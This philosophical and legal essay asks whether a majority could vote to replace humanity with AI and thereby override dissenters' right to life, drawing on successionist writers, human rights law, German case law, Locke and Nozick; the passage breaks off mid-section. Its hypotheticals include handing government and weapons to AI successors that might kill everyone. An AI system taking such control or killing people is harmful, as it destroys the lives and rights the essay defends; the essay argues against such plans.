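# Can a majority vote to replace humanity with AI override each person's right to life?

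## What a vote to replace humanity would decide

AI successionism is the view that artificial intelligence should, or may rightly, take humanity's place. Successionists do not necessarily want anyone to die. Some expect people to merge with machines, some would have people stop having children and leave the world to machines, and a few accept outright extinction. The right to life is, at its core, each person's right not to be killed by others without justification, and human rights treaties forbid "arbitrary" killing. Suppose most people approved a replacement plan in a fair vote, meaning any policy intended to put artificial beings in humanity's place. The dissenters, who voted against it and want to go on living, would be subject to a majority decision, as people routinely are on taxes, borders and schools. Whether a majority may also decide if a person survives depends on what a right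 is and on what exactly the plan would do to the people who refuse it.

### Who argues for replacement

The view's best-known slogan, "worthy successor", comes from Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher. He hopes for a machine mind of such power and wisdom that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide where life goes from here. WIRED reported this definition from a symposium he held in San Francisco in June 2025, and the Center for Genetics and Society republished part of the report. In *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, Faggella describes his interview series as a search for the posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". His definition assumes that "you" would gladly prefer the machine, and it leaves open what happens to a person who would not.

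Faggella held a second, invitation-only symposium in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers, and described the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The attendees included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks involved in American AI policy. Faggella told them that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, that humanity is at present the torch that carries this flame, and that if AI can carry it much further, people should perhaps let it. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a large AI company said it would be acceptable if humans did not survive, since human writing had trained the machines and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. A biologist preferred a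 merger of humans with AI, and expected only a select group to make it through.

A conversation on a hotel balcony is weak evidence of what anyone would do with power. But in Vox's account, neither man spoke of killing people or said what would be owed to those who declined to take part.

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Alberta, argues that succession to AI or to AI-augmented humans is inevitable. His argument, which he gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, has four steps: no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, Sutton recommends meeting this succession with "courage, pride, and a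 sense of adventure". He also thinks that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*.

When the essayist David A. Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton began his reply by saying that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", according to the extract in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Faggella made a similar point in New York when he mocked the idea of tying morality forever to 23 chromosomes. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, seems to have done the same in 2015, when he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for opposing a takeover by digital minds. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, writes that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". These remarks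 are about a species or a material, whereas the right to life belongs to individual people. Someone can think that human DNA is nothing special, and even that a world of machines would be better, and still think it wrong to kill their neighbour.

Michael Druggan, an engineer whom xAI dismissed over his posts about AI, called it selfish when another user wrote "I would prefer my child to live", according to Tech Issues Today. The preference may be selfish, but a poor motive for insisting on one's life does not show that anyone else may take it. A debtor, similarly, still owes money to a creditor who is selfish in demanding repayment.

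### Whether anyone has proposed a vote

No successionist seems to have proposed a ballot on replacing humanity. There are only a few remarks about consent and some proposals to give AI systems political power by constitutional means.

Sutton made the most direct remark near the end of his conversation with Patel, when he said that if there is change, "we want it to be voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. Read strictly, this requires more than majority rule, because if a change passes by 80 votes to 20, the 80 impose it on the 20. The remark is hard to reconcile with the rest of what he says, because if succession is inevitable, it will come whether or not everyone volunteers. Sutton does not say what should happen to those who don't. The first step in his argument also implies that no existing body could hold the vote on humanity's behalf.

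Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, describes the nearest thing to a democratic route to replacing humanity, though he does not propose removing humans. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), he wants AI systems to take over most high-stakes decisions once people have good evidence that the systems are trustworthy, philosophically able and well tested. One of his mechanisms is to give digital minds economic and political rights. These minds could become so numerous that they would end up making nearly every decision, which he regards as liberal democracy consistently applied. In a summary of its podcast with him, the research organisation Forethought adds another mechanism, elected AI representatives ("President Claude"), and the question of whether humans should be able to take power back.

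Adelstein accepts that human voters would lose their influence if digital minds could vote. He replies that the interests of future digital minds outweigh this loss, and that humans could keep the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of the cosmos. The loss he is weighing is a share in collective decisions, which he suspects has only instrumental value. Even if that share may be traded away for the good of billions, it takes a further premise to show that a person's life may be too. But his proposal does raise a difficulty for anyone who would leave the question of replacing humanity to voters. If digital minds vote, humans could become a permanent minority, and any protection they had would have to come from something other than their numbers.

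Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, would do without a vote for a different reason. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, and they want artificial successors only if something else, such as climate change or an incurable virus, is about to end the species. Someone would then have to choose which human traits the successors should inherit. Since an emergency may leave no time for democratic procedures that everyone accepts, they suggest entrusting this choice to an algorithm. The algorithm would not decide whether living people should be replaced.

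Critics of the AI companies have emphasised the lack of a vote more than successionists have. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* objects that, without asking anybody, companies are building a technology that could end humanity. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2016 that the company was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a governance board, but according to the essay, OpenAI did not do this. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi summarised in 2026, the journalist Jasmine Sun said that so few people can build frontier AI that their private beliefs may decide questions for a whole civilisation. Vox reports that several of the wealthy technologists drawn to successionism would rather leave democratic government for space colonies or corporate "startup cities" than win an election under it.

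According to this criticism, the public would vote against replacing humanity. Truthdig cites a 2026 Pew study in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. These figures don't measure support for replacing humanity, though it would be surprising if replacement were more popular than AI in daily life. But if the only thing wrong with replacement is that the public has not agreed to it, a change in public opinion would make it acceptable, so dissenters who want protection whatever the polls show need a different objection.

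### A right against a majority

In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several relations between people. He distinguished claims, privileges, powers and immunities. A dissenter needs both a claim and an immunity, which are easy to confuse.

Anna, the dissenter, has a claim-right that her neighbour not kill her if, and only if, her neighbour owes her a duty not to kill her. The claim and the duty are the same relation, described from her side and from her neighbour's. A power, in Hohfeld's sense, is the ability to change such relations. For example, a speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour on Anna's street might give her a claim that drivers not go faster. If the town council votes to raise the limit to 50, she loses that claim without anyone violating it, because the council had the power to remove it.

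Anna has an immunity when somebody else lacks such a power over her. Her claim is immune from the council, for example, if the council cannot take it away however its members vote. The United States Supreme Court described this kind of protection in 1943, when it struck down a rule requiring schoolchildren to salute the flag. It wrote that fundamental rights "may not be submitted to vote; they depend on the outcome of no elections". Some immunities are stronger than others. An ordinary act of Congress cannot take away an American's freedom of speech, though a constitutional amendment in principle could. Germany's Basic Law bars even amendments that would affect its principle of human dignity. Philosophers have extended Hohfeld's scheme from law to morality, where an immunity means that no decision by others can change what people morally owe to Anna.

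If Anna had a claim-right not to be killed but no immunity against losing it by vote, a majority could vote the claim away and then kill her without violating her rights. With the immunity, the vote does not change her neighbours' duty not to kill her, and anyone who acts on the result violates her right just as he would have without a vote. Holding a right against a majority therefore requires both the claim and the immunity. Having both does not mean that Anna gets her way on everything. She may object to replacement because it would kill her, because it would leave her without grandchildren, or because she does not want to grow old under the government of machines, and a claim-right not to be killed does not obviously cover all of these objections.

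The holder of a claim often has the power to waive it, which means choosing not to insist on it in a given case, as a patient does when she consents to surgery. Some lawyers and philosophers deny that anyone can waive the right to life. If people can, a vote for a deadly plan might waive the voter's own claim. Anna has not waived hers, and the dispute is over whether other people's waivers, however many, give them a power over her.

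Someone could also accept that Anna has both the claim and the immunity and still think that killing her would be justified because it would do so much good. This position denies that her right is a side constraint, a limit on what may be done to a person in pursuit of any goal. On this view, however, the vote is irrelevant, because the size of the benefit would justify killing her even if her side had won.

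### One hundred adults and six plans

Imagine that 100 adults are the only people alive, and that they have no children yet. They vote on whether artificial beings should replace humanity. Everyone understands the proposal, everyone has one vote, and nobody cheats. Eighty vote for replacement and 20, including Anna, vote against, so the majority exceeds the two-thirds that many constitutions require for an amendment. Assume also that the 80 are right that the successors' lives would be richer and happier than human lives. This is a large assumption, but it sets aside whether the successors are worth having and leaves the question of what the 80 may do to the 20.

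The ballot settled the goal and left the means open. The 80 might adopt any of six plans.

1. They kill everyone, themselves included, quickly and without pain. The 80 have agreed to die and the 20 have not.

2. They end births by individual choice. Each of the 80 decides to have no children, and nobody interferes with the 20. All 100 live out their natural lives. The philosopher Derek Shiller has defended replacement of roughly this kind. If Anna and her friends do have children, the plan stalls, and the 80 can only try to persuade them.

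3. They make sterilisation compulsory. Doctors operate on all 100, by force where someone refuses. Nobody dies any sooner than they otherwise would, and humanity ends when the last of the 100 dies of old age.

4. They withdraw land, food or medicine. The 80 turn the farms and the drug factories over to the successors, who need the ground for power stations and computers. Nobody lays a hand on Anna. She starves, or dies of an infection that a course of antibiotics would have cured. The details can vary: the 80 may have seized fields that belonged to the 20, or may only have stopped sharing their own.

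5. They upload everyone's mind, willing or not. A machine scans each brain in fine detail, destroying it in the process, and a computer then runs a program that has the person's memories and character. The 80 believe that people survive this and wake up as the programs. Anna believes that the scan would kill her and that the program would be somebody else.

6. They hand control to AI. The successors receive the government, the industry and the weapons. Probably they will let the 100 live out their lives in comfort, but there is some chance, which could be one in a thousand or one in four, that they will kill them all. The 80 think the gamble worth taking, and Anna has to take it with them.

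## The human rights law position: no vote can authorise arbitrary killing

Plan 1, in which the 80 painlessly kill all 100 people, is the clearest case for a human rights lawyer. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that more than 170 states have joined, recognises every human being's inherent right to life and forbids "arbitrary" deprivation of it. The Covenant does not define "arbitrary". In everyday speech, a fair vote after long debate is close to the opposite of arbitrary, so a successionist could argue that a decision by 80 of 100 people, under rules everyone knew in advance, satisfies the treaty.

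The main authority against this argument is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*. The Committee, a body of 18 independent experts who monitor how states carry out the Covenant, adopted the comment in 2018 to explain how it interprets Article 6.

### Why the killing is arbitrary even after a fair vote

The Committee defines deprivation of life as life-ending harm, caused by an act or omission, that somebody intended or could have foreseen and prevented. Plan 1 plainly meets this definition. It makes no difference that the plan is painless, because Article 6 protects people from "unnatural or premature death". The Committee also reads the article as entitling people to a life with dignity, which is more relevant to plans that end births than to this one.

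A killing that breaks domestic law is, as a rule, arbitrary. But the Committee holds that a killing can be authorised by domestic law and still violate Article 6. A lawful killing can be arbitrary because it is inappropriate, unjust, unpredictable, unreasonable, unnecessary or disproportionate, or because it lacks due process. The 80 could avoid some of these defects by amending the constitution, publishing the law a year ahead and letting every dissenter appeal to a court. These steps would make the killing predictable and might even count as due process, but they would not make it necessary.

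Under the Committee's test, an intentional killing must be "strictly necessary in order to protect life from an imminent threat". Anna threatens nobody's life. The 80 want to kill her so that richer and happier beings can have the world. Even if they are right about those beings, creating new lives is not the same as protecting existing ones from an imminent threat. The size of the majority is not part of this test, so a vote of 99 to 1 would not change the result.

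A different legal argument appeals to proportionality. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that no aim of AI development, including medical research and national defence, could justify human extinction as an unintended result, because that outcome is inherently disproportionate. Most people will agree, but a successionist won't. If the successors' lives would be as good as the 80 believe, the 80 can claim that the benefit is proportionate to the loss, and the lawyer then has to argue about the value of a posthuman future. The imminent-threat rule avoids that argument because it permits intentional killing for only one purpose, which the 80 do not have.

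The right to life is not absolute, and the UN Human Rights Committee names several kinds of killing that may be lawful. Force used in self-defence must be a last resort, be no greater than the threat requires, target only the attacker, and respond to a threat of imminent death or serious injury. If anyone among the 100 could meet these conditions, it would be Anna, defending herself against the person who came to kill her. States that still have the death penalty may use it only after a fair trial and only for the most serious crimes, which the Committee limits to intentional killing. They may never execute people for founding a political opposition group, so organising against replacement could not become a capital crime. In war, lethal force that complies with humanitarian law is generally not arbitrary, but that law forbids attacks on civilians, and the 80 could not escape this ban by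 declaring war on the 20.

The Committee also regards any discriminatory killing as arbitrary, including killing based on political or other opinion. Plan 1 kills supporters and opponents alike, so the 80 could say that they discriminate against nobody, and the lawyer has to rely on necessity instead. If the 80 spared themselves and killed only the 20 for standing in the way, the rule against discrimination would be enough to condemn the killing.

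The method of killing could be a further violation. Killing everyone might involve nuclear weapons or an engineered virus, and the Committee considers the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction incompatible with respect for the right to life, because they are indiscriminate and destroy life on a catastrophic scale. Nuclear-armed states have disputed this reading. A painless and perfectly targeted method would avoid this objection, but the killing would still be arbitrary.

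Even for the 80 who voted for replacement, a ballot is poor evidence of a decision to die. The Committee accepts that some states let doctors help suffering adults, such as the terminally ill, to die, provided that safeguards confirm the patient's "free, informed, explicit and unambiguous decision". Someone might vote for replacement because he thinks it right for humanity and still not want to die himself. Most of the 80 are also presumably healthy, and the Committee asks states to prevent suicides. Their votes do nothing to show that Anna has agreed to her own death.

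### Emergencies, reservations and promises that no one can take back

Article 4 of the Covenant lets governments suspend many rights during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but not the right to life, which lawyers therefore call non-derogable. The right would still apply in the scenario that Lavazza and Vilaça describe, in which people create artificial successors because a catastrophe is about to end the species. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts that an emergency may affect whether a particular act or omission is arbitrary. For example, a hospital with ten ventilators and 50 dying patients does not act arbitrarily merely because it fails to save them all. But a government still could not kill anyone intentionally without an imminent threat to life, and killing the last survivors of a catastrophe would protect none of them.

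In the Committee's view, a state also could not have joined the Covenant with a reservation exempting itself from the ban on arbitrary killing. A reservation is a statement by which a state joining a treaty excludes or modifies part of it for itself. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3553rd meeting* (2018) shows how contested this part of the general comment was. The rapporteur reminded his colleagues that the United States had already entered several reservations to Article 6. The US government doubted the Committee's approach to reservations. Canada objected to calling the obligations in Article 6 "peremptory", a term for norms so fundamental that no treaty may override them. The Committee kept the word, although one member warned that the UN's International Law Commission might not decide that every aspect of the right to life has this status.

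The Committee's position on the death penalty comes closest to the immunity that a dissenter needs. It calls abolition "legally irrevocable", so once a state has abolished the penalty, no later majority may bring it back. Politicians do not always accept this. In 2017, ten years after the Philippines joined an international protocol abolishing the death penalty, its House of Representatives voted to restore it, but the bill stalled in the Senate. On the Committee's reading, if the 100 lived in a state that had abolished executions, the 80 could not reintroduce them for the 20, even for a newly invented offence. The 80 also could not vote themselves an amnesty for killing the 20, since the Committee considers amnesties for intentional killers generally incompatible with the right to life.

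### A German law that allowed the state to kill some to save others

The 80 do not claim that killing Anna would save anybody. A state that kills innocent people to save others has a better reason than theirs, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected even that reason. The leading case is its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006), on the Aviation Security Act. Parliament passed the Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a hijacking in January 2003, when an armed man threatened to crash a small aircraft into the European Central Bank in Frankfurt. One provision allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if somebody meant to use it to destroy human lives and nothing else could avert the danger. Six people brought a complaint, arguing that they often flew and that the Act let the state deliberately kill the victims of a hijacking. The court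 declared the provision void.

One of the court's reasons was that the constitution's division of powers did not allow the federal government to use military weapons in disaster relief. The other was that shooting down the plane would violate the passengers' right to life and their dignity. Germany's Basic Law lets parliament limit the right to life by statute, so that right alone might not have been enough to strike down the Act. But the court read it together with the guarantee of human dignity, which forbids the state to turn a person into a "mere object" of its action. By shooting down the plane, the state would be using the passengers' deaths to save other people, and deciding on its own whether the passengers lived. Parliament could have fixed the division-of-powers problem by amending the constitution, but no majority could have removed the dignity objection, because the principle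 of dignity cannot be amended.

Two of the arguments the court rejected could also be made for a vote on replacement. One was that people who board a plane consent to the state shooting it down if hijackers take over. The court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction". A successionist might similarly claim that everyone who votes consents to the result, but the dissenters have just voted against it. The other argument was that the passengers would die anyway. The court replied that the constitution protects a life regardless of how long it will last, and that officials could rarely be certain that nobody on board would survive. Someone could make a similar argument from Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable. It would be weaker than the one the court rejected, because the passengers might have had only minutes left, while Anna probably has decades.

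The court also considered the state's duty to protect the lives of people on the ground. It held that the state may fulfil this duty only by constitutional means, and that the passengers also had a right to protection. The state could in principle use force against an aircraft carrying only the attackers, because they could end the danger themselves by giving up their plan.

The court expressly left open whether citizens must sacrifice their lives if this is the only way to save the community and its legal order from an attack meant to destroy them. A government fighting for its survival might build an argument on that, but the 80 cannot, since their plan would end the community. Nor did the court decide whether a minister or a pilot who went ahead anyway would be guilty of a crime. It also stressed how little anyone on the ground can know about events in a cockpit, so a critic could read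 the judgment as partly about uncertainty. But neither the reply to the "doomed anyway" argument nor the objection to using people as objects depends on uncertainty. Outside Germany the judgment has only persuasive force, and it will not persuade someone who thinks the state should always save as many people as possible.

### The gap in the Genocide Convention

Killing all of humanity may not legally be genocide, because the Genocide Convention of 1948 defines genocide as any of five acts committed with intent to destroy, in whole or in part, "a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, as such". The acts include killing members of the group and imposing measures intended to prevent births within it, so a perpetrator can commit genocide without killing anybody. *Cultural Genocide's Surrogates* recounts how the states that adopted the treaty narrowed an earlier, broader idea of genocide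 to certain kinds of physical and biological harm, and dropped nearly all the proposed forms of "cultural" genocide.

The Convention does not protect groups like the 20, who have a political opinion in common. The states that negotiated the treaty took political groups out of the draft. If the 80 sterilised the 20 for opposing replacement, the clause on preventing births would not apply. It might apply if the 20 were the only Catholics among the 100 and the 80 wanted to get rid of Catholics.

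Humanity as a whole is not on the list either. A prosecutor could argue that whoever intends to destroy everyone necessarily intends to destroy every nation and every religion. The defence would point to the words "as such" and argue that Anna's killers would be killing her because she is human, not because of her nationality. No court has had to decide which side is right.

Crimes against humanity, another category of international crime, fill much of this gap. World Without Genocide's *From genocide to a new global human rights crime … crimes against humanity* presents them as the answer to atrocities against a general population that has no race, religion, ethnicity or nationality in common. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, includes murder, extermination and enforced sterilisation among these crimes if they are part of a widespread or systematic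 attack on any civilian population. The killings in plan 1 and the forced operations in plan 3 would probably qualify. However, no court could try the killings after plan 1 succeeded, because nobody would be left to bring the charge.

In *Endangering Humanity*, the political theorist McKinnon (2017) proposed a crime that prosecutors could charge before anyone dies. She calls it postericide and defines it as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". By near extinction she means that too few people remain to reproduce reliably, or that a process is under way that will soon wipe out the species if it continues. Anyone who starts such a process or makes it worse could be guilty. She models the crime on drunk driving, where a prosecutor must prove that the driver was over the legal alcohol limit, but not that he would have hit anyone on that journey.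 International courts try individuals, so even if a state or company did the damage, the defendants would be people responsible for its conduct.

The victims of postericide need not belong to any particular group. The philosopher Larry May argued that international crimes harm humanity when they target people for characteristics such as their ethnicity. That requirement would exclude a danger to everybody. McKinnon rejects this part of his theory and finds it more plausible that international criminal law exists to protect basic rights from widespread or systematic violation. A danger of near extinction makes everyone's basic rights insecure.

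Plan 1 would be intentional postericide. Plan 6, in which the 80 hand control to AI and hope for the best, might be reckless postericide, even if the AI never harmed anyone. Winning a vote would not obviously be a defence. McKinnon gives two examples of how such conduct could arise, and in one of them an elected president keeps a campaign promise to abandon the Paris climate agreement, although McKinnon does not claim to have shown who would be guilty. Plan 2 would not be postericide. McKinnon imagines that most people freely decide to stop having children, and she declines to say that they violate anyone's right to security, because that would give people a duty to procreate.

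Postericide is a proposal and not yet law. McKinnon leaves the details of fault and group responsibility for later work, and concedes that a new crime might weaken an already fragile system or lead powerful people to hide what they are doing. *International criminal law and the future of humanity* proposes a narrower crime, omnicide, defined as the intentional destruction of humanity and distinct from both genocide and crimes against humanity. Because it requires intent, omnicide would not cover people who risk everyone's life without wanting anyone to die, and they probably outnumber those who intend to destroy humanity.

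### Whom the treaty binds, and who would enforce it

The UN Human Rights Committee's general comments are authoritative but not binding. The International Court of Justice said in 2010 that it gives "great weight" to the Committee's interpretations of the Covenant but does not have to follow them. States sometimes resist them openly. According to the Committee's record of its drafting debate, Canada, Britain and the United States objected to closing passages that connected the right to life with war and peace, and the British and American governments thought the Committee was exceeding its mandate. The Committee kept the passages, with amendments.

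The case against plan 1 relies partly on the text of the Covenant, which bans arbitrary killing and the suspension of Article 6. It also relies on the Committee's interpretation that intentional killing requires an imminent threat to life and that abolition is irrevocable. A state that rejected those interpretations would still have to explain why killing 20 people who threaten nobody is not arbitrary. It is hard to think of an explanation that would not also allow a majority to kill any minority whose absence it preferred.

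Enforcement is the weakest part of the system. The Committee can hear an individual's complaint only against a state that has accepted a separate protocol, and it cannot make a government comply with its findings. The two countries that lead in AI have not fully committed to the treaty. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992 with a declaration that its main articles do not take effect in American courts without further legislation, and has not accepted the complaints protocol. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life is also part of customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. That would extend the obligation to China but would not provide a court to enforce it.

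The law's coverage of companies is a larger gap, since the successionists whose remarks have reached the press work more often in technology firms and universities than in governments. International human rights law binds states. Firms are also expected to respect human rights under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, but Druzin and colleagues note that these principles create no legal duty. If a company carried out plan 1, its managers would be murderers under ordinary criminal law, but the company would not have breached the Covenant. The state would have breached it if it had authorised the killing or failed to take reasonable steps against a foreseeable threat. On this second ground, Druzin and colleagues argue that states are already obliged to regulate AI development to reduce the risk of extinction, even though nobody knows how large the risk is. They also say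 that no legal framework for this threat exists yet.

Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, seems to see the same need. On 7 September 2026, he told the Human Rights Council, a body of governments separate from the Committee, that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He called on countries that host or supply AI development to agree on what the technology must never do, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

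*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes that AI systems learn to predict which of their possible actions would violate negative human rights, and discard those actions. Negative human rights are rights against harmful interference, such as the right to life. Organisations that develop AI would have duties, as would states. This could protect Anna where the Covenant does not apply, but the proposal counts an action as a violation if and only if a designated system of adjudication would judge it to be one. If the 80 could appoint the adjudicators or rewrite the convention they apply, a vote could still settle whether the machines may kill her. She would therefore need an immunity against the people who write the machines' rules, in addition to the claim against the machines that the proposal gives her.

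### Self-determination and withdrawal from the Covenant

A majority could also appeal to Article 1 of the Covenant, which gives all peoples the right of self-determination, by which they "freely determine their political status". A people may dissolve its state, join another one or write a new constitution, and a successionist could ask why it may not also give up its place to artificial beings. The argument has some legal weight, because the International Law Commission's 2022 list of peremptory norms includes self-determination but not the right to life as such. However, the list was not meant to be complete, and it also includes the prohibition of crimes against humanity, which plan 1 would almost certainly violate. Switzerland lets citizens propose and vote on constitutional amendments, but their proposals may not violate peremptory norms.

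Article 5 of the Covenant blocks the argument more directly. It provides that nothing in the treaty gives any state, group or person a right to do anything aimed at destroying the rights it recognises, or at limiting them more than it allows. This covers the 80 whether they act as a government, a movement or private individuals, so they cannot use Article 1 to justify killing that the treaty otherwise prohibits. The case that the killing is arbitrary still has to come from Article 6, because Article 5 does not settle which limits on the right to life the treaty allows.

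Self-determination is also an odd basis for plan 1. A people exercises it by choosing how to live together and how to develop, and after plan 1 there would be no people to do either. The Committee wrote in 1984 that self-determination is particularly important because individual human rights depend on it. If that is why peoples have the right, it can hardly include a power to kill the individuals whose rights it is meant to protect.

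If voters wanted replacement, their government might try to leave the Covenant. Many treaties, including the European Convention on Human Rights and the Genocide Convention, allow a state to withdraw after giving notice, but the Covenant has no such clause. Under the general law of treaties, a state may then withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. North Korea announced its withdrawal in August 1997, and the UN Secretary-General replied that this would require the consent of all the other parties.

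Later that year, the Committee explained why it also thought withdrawal impossible. The states that drafted the Covenant had put a withdrawal clause in the complaints protocol, which they negotiated at the same time, so they must have left one out of the Covenant deliberately. The Committee added that the rights belong to the people living in a state's territory, who keep them when the government changes. Anna would therefore keep her rights under the Covenant even if the 80 elected a government that renounced it.

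But states made the Covenant, and all of them together could end it, because the law of treaties lets the parties terminate any treaty by unanimous consent. Customary law and peremptory norms would survive, though these too depend on what states accept. So the legal immunity is strong against a majority in one country but weaker against an agreement among all the world's governments, which is roughly what a worldwide decision to replace humanity would require. To be protected against such an agreement, Anna would need a right that does not depend on governments' consent.

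## The natural rights position: a majority has no power over a person's life

Natural rights are rights people have whether or not any government recognises them, so no agreement between governments could take Anna's away. John Locke gave the classic account of these rights in *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), and the American philosopher Robert Nozick revived the tradition in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Both held that a government or a majority has only the authority individuals have given it. They disagreed about whether a person may consent to her own death, but neither thought her neighbours could consent for her.

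### Locke: nobody can hand over a power they lack

Locke was arguing against absolute kings, but his argument works just as well against a majority. It has six steps.

1. God made human beings and owns them, so nobody has the liberty to destroy himself. Locke argues this in section 6.
2. Section 6 adds that God did not make people for one another's use. Nobody may kill anyone else either, except to punish an offender or, as section 16 explains, to stop an attacker.
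3. Nobody can give away more power than he has. Since a person has no right to end his own life, section 23 concludes, he cannot give that right to another person.
4. A political community begins when individuals agree to form one, and from then on its majority decides for all of them. This is the argument of sections 95 to 99.
5. According to section 135, the community has only the powers that its members had before they joined and then gave up to it.
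6. It follows, in the same section, that no legislature or majority can have a right to destroy the people it governs.

Locke uses "power" to mean a right to do something, since people are able to kill themselves and each other. The 80 cannot create a right to kill Anna by acting together, because none of them has any authority over her life. In Hohfeld's terms, Anna has an immunity against them. Even a unanimous vote would not create this right, because Anna has no right to end her own life and so cannot give one to the group.

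Locke did think governments could execute murderers. Given step 5, he could explain this only by saying that individuals had a right to punish before any government existed, which he admitted would seem "a very strange doctrine" to some readers. Punishment must be proportionate to the offence, and a murderer forfeits his life by his own crime, but Anna has forfeited nothing by voting no.

Locke still supported majority rule. He argued that a community has to move in one direction, and that it should naturally go where the greater number carries it. Requiring unanimity would paralyse it, because illness and business keep people away from meetings and those who attend disagree. But in section 99 he limits what members hand over to "all the power, necessary to the ends for which they unite into society". They unite to protect their lives, liberty and possessions. Majority rule determines how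 the community uses its power but does not enlarge it.

Locke's passage on taxation doesn't give the majority power over Anna's life, though it seems to pose a more serious problem for her. He writes in section 140 that a government may tax a man only with "his own consent, i.e. the consent of the majority". One could object that if the majority's consent counts as Anna's when it takes her money, it also counts as hers when it takes her life. But by step 3, Anna could authorise the community to collect some of her money because she may give it away, while on Locke's view she could never give anyone a right to kill her.

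His argument also bears on plan 6, the handover of control to AI. In section 149 he denies that any "man or society of men" may deliver its preservation to the absolute will of another. The people may choose new rulers, and this passage does not require them to be human. But the people may not give those rulers unlimited power over anyone's life, so a handover that gave AI such power could be illegitimate even if the AI never killed anybody.

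A worldwide vote would face the further problem that humanity has never agreed to form one community. Locke thought that only such an agreement could end the state of nature between independent states, in which they have no common government. Without it, a majority of the world's population would have no more authority over Anna than a crowd of strangers has.

If the 80 tried to kill her anyway, she would have the right to fight back. Locke writes in section 20 that violence by officials is still violence, however it is "coloured with the name, pretences, or forms of law", and in section 168 he allows even a single person to resist when no judge on earth will hear the case. He argues that this right will not cause constant disorder, because it has no effect until the majority feel the grievance. The right would therefore do little to protect the 20, whose grievance is against the majority.

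### Nozick: a person may consent to death, but only for herself

Nozick rejected the ban on suicide. He thought that people own themselves and may do anything to themselves, or let others do it, unless they owe it to a third party not to. The 80 may therefore agree to die, but they may not make that choice for Anna.

Nozick treats a person's right to life as a side constraint, which means that others may not kill her, whatever good would come of it. Killing her to prevent five murders would serve the goal of having fewer people killed, but it would violate the constraint. Nozick left open, though, in a brief remark, whether the constraint still holds when violating it would avert a catastrophe.

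Nozick defends the constraint by distinguishing a sacrifice within one life from the sacrifice of one person for others. When people go to the dentist, they accept pain now to avoid worse pain later, and the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. Nozick argues that society cannot justify a loss to some of its members by a greater gain overall in the same way, because there is no "social entity" that bears the loss and later enjoys the gain. There are only separate people, each with one life, and using one of them for the others benefits only the others.

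This is a good reply to the way successionists like to describe humanity, as a single being that gives something up for a cause it cares about. Faggella calls humanity a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and others compare it to a parent making way for its children. No such being exists in plan 1, where 80 people give up their lives for a cause they believe in and kill 20 others who do not believe in it.

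Nozick admits that the separateness of people does not by itself rule out forcing something on a person for her own good. In plan 5, forced uploading, the 80 sincerely expect Anna to wake up as a program and be better off, so they could deny that they are sacrificing her for anyone else. To forbid the upload, Nozick has to add a second premise, that each person has a life of her own to lead. This premise is plausible, but the 80 could accept that people are separate without accepting it.

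In *The Tale of the Slave*, a well-known passage from the same book, Nozick asks the reader to imagine being a slave in nine successive cases. The master is brutal at first, but then beats slaves only for breaking his rules, and later divides things among them according to need and merit. He next gives them four days a week to themselves, and then lets them work in the city if they send him three-sevenths of their wages. In the sixth case, he lets his 10,000 other slaves vote on how to use the reader's wages and which activities to forbid the reader. They later let the reader join their discussions, then promise to count the reader's vote if theirs are tied, though they never are. Finally, they count the reader's vote along with all the others. Nozick ends by asking which of these changes "made it no longer the tale of a slave".

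Many readers will answer that citizens of a democracy are not slaves, and that the story stops being about a slave somewhere before the ninth case. An equal vote gives a person a standing that the slave in the first case did not have. But someone can reject what Nozick implies about ordinary government and still accept the narrower point Anna needs, which is that counting her ballot cannot turn her refusal into permission. The other 99 adults voted 80 to 19 for replacement, and her ballot made it 80 to 20. She had a fair share in the decision and used it to refuse. The 10,000 in Nozick's story also only take wages and forbid activities. Even if a vote could make those demands legitimate, it would take a separate argument to show that it could also make killing the outvoted person legitimate.

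### Waiving the right and giving it up for good

In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, Feinberg (1977) asked how someone with an inalienable right to life could let a doctor kill her. His answer is useful here because people use "inalienable" for several kinds of protection.

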